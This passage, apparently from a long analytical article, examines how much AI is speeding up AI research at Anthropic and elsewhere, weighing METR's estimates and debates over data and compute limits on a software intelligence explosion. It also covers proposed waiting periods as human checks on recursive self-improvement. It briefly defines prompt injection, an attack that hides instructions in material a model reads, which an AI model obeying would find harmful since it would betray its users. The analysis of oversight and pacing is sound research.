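U = M^β,

where U is the increase in a researcher's output, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that went to coding. If β is one half and M is 8, U is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only the coding, so thinking, planning and discussing results hold the total back.

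In Kwa's model, the other half of the job limits the speedup less than it would if every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions. With fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output, because the other half would still take as long as before, and the amount of code could only double too. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, researchers must be writing code they would not have bothered with before. The model assumes they do this because the extra code is worth something.

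Some of the extra code may be worth very little. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who had AI redo a project's whole statistical analysis for one sanity check, work nobody would have done by hand. AI may also use more lines than a person would. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, the increase after correcting for length is 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and estimates that researchers' output has risen by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1.

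Kwa's best guess is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and nobody has measured how Anthropic's researchers divided their time before AI.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers get 2.5 times as much done, models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.8 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour.

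Cotra works backwards from METR's result to a much larger number. Models improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power for training. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If the contribution from training compute stays at 0.5, the contribution from better methods must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for total progress to double from 1 to 2, so researchers have to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding improvements, so tripling the pace takes 3², or nine, times the labour.

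Cotra estimates that the doubling required a four- to ninefold increase in labour when the acceleration began, allowing for uncertainty. It may now require about a tenfold increase, because the easiest improvements are made first and each new one takes more work. Under Kwa's formula, the same doubling requires only a third of that. The two figures differ partly because Cotra counts training compute separately and allows for ideas getting harder to find. Both are estimates, not measurements, and depend on exponents that nobody outside the laboratories can check.

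Cotra notes that ten times is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In one of its earlier experiments, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, among other things.

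Self-reported gains also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

| What increased | Comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | Early 2020s to second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Researchers' output, from Kwa's model | Same | About 2.5 times |
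| Speed at own work, from Slack polls | Working without AI, October 2026 | About 12 times |
| Labour needed to explain METR's result, from Cotra's model | Without AI, October 2026 | About 10 times |
| Rate of progress on benchmarks | Before and after October 2025 | 1.9 times |

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's self-improvement index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. The 16.2-point difference compares two models, whereas METR compared a company's rates of progress in two periods, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became 16% faster. Converting the difference into a change in the rate of progress would require data on how OpenAI's researchers use the models and what else limits their work.

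### What staff still decide

Anthropic's engineers still choose what to work on, review Claude's code and decide what to merge, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) explains. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Choosing among ideas matters more when experiments take less work, because many quick experiments can still produce nothing useful. Models were weak at making this choice in Epoch AI's tests.

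The company also decides how to divide its computing power among training runs, experiments and safety work, and when to release a model. Anthropic was already using some of the models in METR's data internally but had not made them public. So a model may help develop the next one for months before outsiders can test it.

A model in a loop such as AZR produces material for its own next update, whereas Anthropic's researchers use Claude throughout the building of a different, later model. Agents like those in ImproveAnyTask come closer to building models alone, but only small ones. A laboratory can use all three approaches at once, and METR's benchmark figures would not distinguish between them.

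Anthropic uses a more demanding definition of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. The company says it hasn't reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. But it also warns that this could happen soon, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has urged the industry to pause.

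METR likewise understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

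## The dispute over human data and computing power

Without METR's redacted analysis, outsiders have to rely on public evidence when they argue about what could limit AI progress. They disagree mainly about human-made data, such as expert demonstrations and practice tasks, and about the compute researchers need for experiments.

### Why a shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that a shortage of data would delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems do AI research themselves and each advance comes sooner than the last, even with little or no new hardware. Davidson considers three ways data could run short.

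- Quantity: the company needs more data of a kind it already has, such as more coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- Quality: it needs data that show the same skills at a higher level, such as an expert's full solution to a hard problem.
- Coverage: it needs data on skills that its collection leaves out. It may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets, for example, but no record of how anyone built one.

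Davidson doesn't expect the amount of data to matter much during such an explosion. Better training methods produce the same ability from less data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments.

Quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data a company can easily get from experts or from things they have built. Once AI is better than the experts, it learns little from their demonstrations and has to make better examples itself. It could do this by thinking for longer, or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Experts already write some tasks that they can mark but couldn't solve, which is an example of the generation–verification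 gap. So progress above the ceiling is possible, but it takes more effort than copying an expert.

Coverage could get worse as AI research advances. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. The next models may then be worse at using the new design than today's models are at using the Transformer, until the company generates a lot of practice material or finds a way for models to learn from less. Davidson calls this setback a "paradigm tax".

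Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. But he thinks a shortage of data might significantly prolong the period before it, when AI is still catching up with human researchers, because few records exist of skills such as choosing a promising experiment. So human data could be an important limit today even if his argument is right.

### Three steps with a handicap

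Suppose three improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months if good data were plentiful. If a lack of human examples made each one take 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total would rise from 21 months to 31.5, but each step would still take half as long as the one before. Davidson's own example, in Forethought's footnotes, has steps of 4 months and 1 month that become 6 and 1.5.

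The argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. The table shows what happens to the same three steps if it grows.

| Extra time at each step | Months for each step | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3 | Speeds up |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 18, 9, 4.5 | Speeds up just as sharply, but starts slower |
| 50%, 100%, 150% | 18, 12, 7.5 | Speeds up less |
| 50%, 200%, 500% | 18, 18, 18 | Stays constant |
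| 50%, 350%, 1,250% | 18, 27, 40.5 | Slows down |

In the fourth row, the time needed is multiplied by 1.5, then 3, then 6. The multiplier doubles each time, which exactly cancels the halving that would otherwise occur. A multiplier that grows more slowly weakens the acceleration, and one that grows faster turns it into a slowdown.

Davidson expects a constant handicap because, above the ceiling, neither the current step nor the next one can draw on human experts. He also considers that data may get gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling. In that case, past progress already includes the slowdown, which would end once AI passed the ceiling. But data could also keep getting harder to improve above the ceiling, if it becomes increasingly hard to tell whether an answer is right.

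R-Zero is a small example of a growing handicap, since its majority vote became less reliable as its problems got harder. Self-Guided Self-Play avoided this problem because Lean checks hard proofs as reliably as easy ones. Davidson's assumption is therefore most plausible for the parts of AI research that a program can score, such as testing whether a change makes a model train faster, and less plausible for judging whether a new line of research is worth a year's work.

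### Skills that nobody has written down

The magazine Transformer set out the opposing case in July 2026 in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. One of the sceptics it interviewed is Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI. He points out that AI research takes many skills that people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running enormous computer clusters, and that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads.

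Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. The internet has the code that programmers wrote, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning ten times as much from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples.

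Davidson replies that an AI company has direct access to AI research because the work happens in its own offices. The company can see where its models fail, have its experts write demonstrations, and build practice tasks for the weak points. This is a good answer for AI research, though the approach still takes the experts' time. For other jobs, Davidson suggests recording people at work. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

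Reed has considered a similar plan for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. He thinks that even if every employee wore a camera, described their work and helped the AI with its problems, it would take months to collect enough data, the first attempt would fail, and engineers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to add up to several years.

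The two estimates measure different things. Davidson's four months cover only collecting the recordings, and he assumes that AI will by then have invented a way to learn as efficiently as people do. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing something so new. If he is right, the recordings would be used to train models that still need far more examples than people do.

Companies might also refuse to hand over recordings that contain their trade secrets. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay more than the secrets are worth to their owners, or train a model that only the owner can use. He accepts that mistrust, resistance from employees or legal barriers could block such deals, but expects competition to push companies to make them.

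### Scarce experts

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing such environments takes people who are very good at these attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many of those people to hire. He says anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop". His company sells this expertise, so he has a reason to stress its value, but he also knows first-hand how hard it is to find.

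Davidson answers that AI can increasingly do this work, since it can write tests, invent tasks and spend a long time producing one good demonstration. McIntyre agrees that this might happen eventually. The experiments with self-made tasks support both views. SGS's proposer wrote useful theorems itself, but the guide that scored them relied on instructions from people.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the need for experts to be much larger. He suspects models will require "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field where they need to be competent. Davidson replies that people confuse a trained network with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. If AI researchers find a method that learns quickly from a few examples, it should work for law and medicine as well as for code.

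AlphaZero supports only part of this reply. Its method did transfer between games, but the rules of each game also let it practice without limit and gave every match a definite result. Most occupations offer neither. A method that transfers well would reduce the number of examples Patel thinks are needed, but people would still have to supply some for each field and find a way to judge the model's work.

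### Slow trials in the real world

Reed's other worry is that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would have only tests to go by. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. He also argues that some information doesn't exist until a product reaches its market, because customers' preferences show only in what they do, so no simulation could supply it in advance. Retraining a model for one benchmark, as ImproveAnyTask does, has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

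Davidson proposes developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, along with a few real jobs. This would expose a method that works only for code, but it would be less likely to expose a fault that all the automatic tests share. The chance of catching such a fault would depend largely on how many real jobs are included.

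Self-driving cars are the usual example of how slow real trials can be. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that compares the cars' development with AlphaZero's. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, while self-driving has taken decades because safety and practical problems limit how quickly each new version can gather experience on the road. Davidson's side also uses driving as an example, arguing that much more efficient learning must be possible because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of what Waymo's cars needed.

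Both points are correct, but they concern different delays. A better learning method reduces the practice a car needs, but not the driving needed to show that it is safe. If the standard is less than one serious crash per million miles, a car that just fails it still has a 5% chance of driving three million miles without a serious crash. Testers therefore need about three million miles without one to be 95% confident that a car meets the standard, however quickly it learned. Much of AI research has no such requirement, since a failed experiment usually wastes only time and money. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about medicine, factories and transport than about AI research itself.

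Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about timing. Davidson's side thinks AI could start to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect it to take five years, 20 years or longer.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Even with all the data it wants, an AI that does research has to test its ideas, and experiments need compute. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They call them complements if each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the relation with a standard formula:

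F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is the total research effort, K is compute, and L is labour by people or AI. The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ), the same form as Greenblatt's rule for the pace of research.

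Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, both have equal weight, and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.46 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the laboratory doubles its researchers, research effort rises by 46% if the inputs are substitutes and by 33% in the milder case of complements, a difference that would be hard to detect. With 100 times the researchers, effort rises 30-fold if the inputs are substitutes but doesn't quite double in the milder case of complements. AI could increase research labour by factors like this, so forecasts depend on the large increases on the right side of the table, while most evidence comes from smaller increases nearer the left.

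According to Whitfill and Wu, a software intelligence explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could set it off. They consider this unlikely.

### Two estimates that contradict each other

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute is a good substitute for staff, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

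The first estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. By this estimate, AI researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips.

But the largest models also grew, and a researcher may need experiments at close to their scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of such experiments it could support. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and large experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

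The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If an hour on a chip costs half as much but a large experiment needs ten times as many hours, the experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like switching to a cheaper substitute if we treat them as buying chips, but like paying more for something they couldn't do without if we treat them as buying experiments.

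Neither estimate is reliable. They rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, some with guessed wages. Whitfill and Wu also lacked direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same value in every year, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies choose that number. The first estimate has a different weakness, because it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, under another way of calculating the price of compute. The second stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

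### Later evidence on compute

Davidson had argued a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that large experiments can't be so essential. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but Davidson saw no sign of that. He also expects better algorithms to let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

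Estimates of σ from the wider economy are mostly below 1. An estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a company had. Davidson thinks 0.7 is too low for AI research because factories have no equivalent of smarter researchers who get more out of each experiment. His preferred range for σ, about 0.83 to 1, puts the limit at 32 times the current speed or higher. Even so, he gave only a 10–40% chance that compute limits would allow an explosion, which he defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

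In 2026, Davidson added that some new methods work well only in larger models trained with more compute. If this accounts for half of past progress, he says, it "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. So although he is confident that data won't prevent one, he is much less sure about compute.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill reached a more pessimistic result in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. They estimated how much software improves when research effort doubles. A return of 1 means it doubles too, and progress can feed on itself only if the return is above 1. Their estimates fell both above and below 1, with wide uncertainty, but they assume that researchers and compute grow together. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If AI multiplies only the researchers and σ is 1, the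 return is therefore about a third as large, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a newer calculation based on how much AI already helps research. They measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three numbers: the effect of research effort on algorithms, of better models on research effort, and of better algorithms on models. They put the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, so one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate the current gain at roughly 9%, which gives a product of about 0.59 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5).

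On this estimate, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade without more chips or people. The 9% figure seems to be rising, but it comes largely from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's experiments have shown to be unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. They describe the evidence on whether labour can replace compute as inconclusive, and notably both Whitfill and Wu are co-authors.

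Automated research uses compute to run both the AI researchers and their experiments. A company with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between the two, so every extra AI researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the compute used to run the researchers and leaves the compute used for experiments to future work.

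### Friction

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI progress to be closer to linear than explosive, even with AI doing much of the work. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop loses something at each stage, so adding agents and compute increases repetition and waste.

One loss arises because agents are good at improving one clear score, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. AutoTrainess avoids this problem by training a separate model for each test.

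Another loss comes from running many agents in parallel. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n),

where p is the share of the work that n workers can divide among themselves. If 80% of a project can be divided, ten agents make it 3.6 times as fast and a thousand make it almost five times as fast. No number of agents can do better than five, because the remaining fifth takes as long as before.

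*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a related point about research in general. Two identical factories produce twice as many goods as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery.

Lambert also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the compute. An agent might spend less than a million dollars a day on small improvements, but a company is unlikely to let AI systems direct billions of dollars' worth of experiments on their own. He considers this a minor friction that better models won't remove.

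METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled doesn't settle the dispute, because Lambert had predicted a big step in 2026 as companies made the easiest improvements. The doubling could be that step or the start of something faster. Lambert also assumes, in applying Amdahl's law, that the work keeps its present form. Researchers with thousands of agents might switch to methods that are easier to divide up, as Davidson expects. Lambert's remaining limits are the judgment of a few people and the time experiments take. Here it can be hard to separate human input from compute, since good judgment saves compute by avoiding useless experiments, and mistakes matter less when compute is plentiful.

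### What companies spend

AI companies spend far more on compute than on outside data. Transformer puts the figures at tens of billions of dollars a year for compute and billions for data. More exact numbers exist for compute than for data.

| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Training and experiments |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, first nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion | Research and serving customers |
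| The same, third quarter of 2026 alone | $9.9 billion | Research and serving customers |
| Mercor, mid-2026 | About $2 billion a year | All customers' payments for expert work |
| Surge AI | About $1 billion a year | All customers' payments for data |

Epoch AI estimated the 2025 figure from press reports. The research firm Sacra gives the 2026 figures, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the part for the first six months. Anthropic's filing also shows plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

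Anthropic spent over three times as much on compute in one quarter as Mercor and Surge AI together receive from all their customers in a year. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Anthropic uses much of its compute to answer customers' requests. But Davidson warns that the data companies' revenue also overstates what laboratories spend on experts, because it includes the companies' margins, payments for simpler work, and sales to customers other than the laboratories.

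### Why the larger bill may not be the tighter limit

A bakery spends far more on flour than on yeast, but it can't make ordinary bread without either. Its bills show the quantity and price of each, but not that running out of yeast could stop the day's baking.

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs and can buy as much of an input as it wants at a steady price, the input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of it. Suppose a company spends $9 billion on compute and $1 billion on data. Then 1% more compute raises its research output by 0.9%, and 1% more data raises it by 0.1%. But the extra compute costs $90 million and the extra data $10 million, so an extra dollar brings the same gain whether it is spent on compute or data. This is true of any company that has divided its budget well, whatever the shares are.

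These conditions often don't hold for data. If McIntyre can't find another expert on prompt injection, his customers' spending stays low because experts are scarce. Much human data, including most web text and user ratings, also costs little or nothing. When a model generates practice problems, the cost is counted as compute. Transformer cites guesses that this kind of work takes about 20% of compute, which would add billions to each company's data spending.

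Average spending is also a poor guide to the value of the first examples, which can help much more than later ones, as they seemed to in R-Few. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research is also based on spending shares, so the same doubts apply to it.

Direct experiments would be better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Neither proposal covers human data, but a laboratory could test its effect by randomly varying how many expert examples each team receives.

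### People as a deliberate check

People act as a check on AI research when it could go on without them but a rule makes it wait, which can slow the research even if human work isn't scarce. They are a needed input if the models would improve less without their work. The people who wrote the guide's instructions for SGS were an input, because without those instructions the proposer had drifted into proposing useless theorems. A manager who must approve each release is a check. An engineer who reviews an AI's code can be both, by catching mistakes that would have harmed the model and by stopping changes that break a safety rule.

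In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes requiring a company that has trained a new leading model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for AI research. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this and other proposals for legislation, including risk assessments and outside testing. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model.

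The main objection is that the wait would gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

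The delay is small because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If a new model makes research 25% faster, a 60-day wait loses the company only 12 days, because it would have taken 48 days to do the same work with the new model. If the new model doubled the pace, the loss would be 30 days. The wait therefore slows research most when each model speeds it up a great deal, which is the situation Amodei wants to control. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The figure of 126 days is a rough guide, because it also depends on the forecasting model's assumptions about how quickly AI will improve.

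Other critics want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
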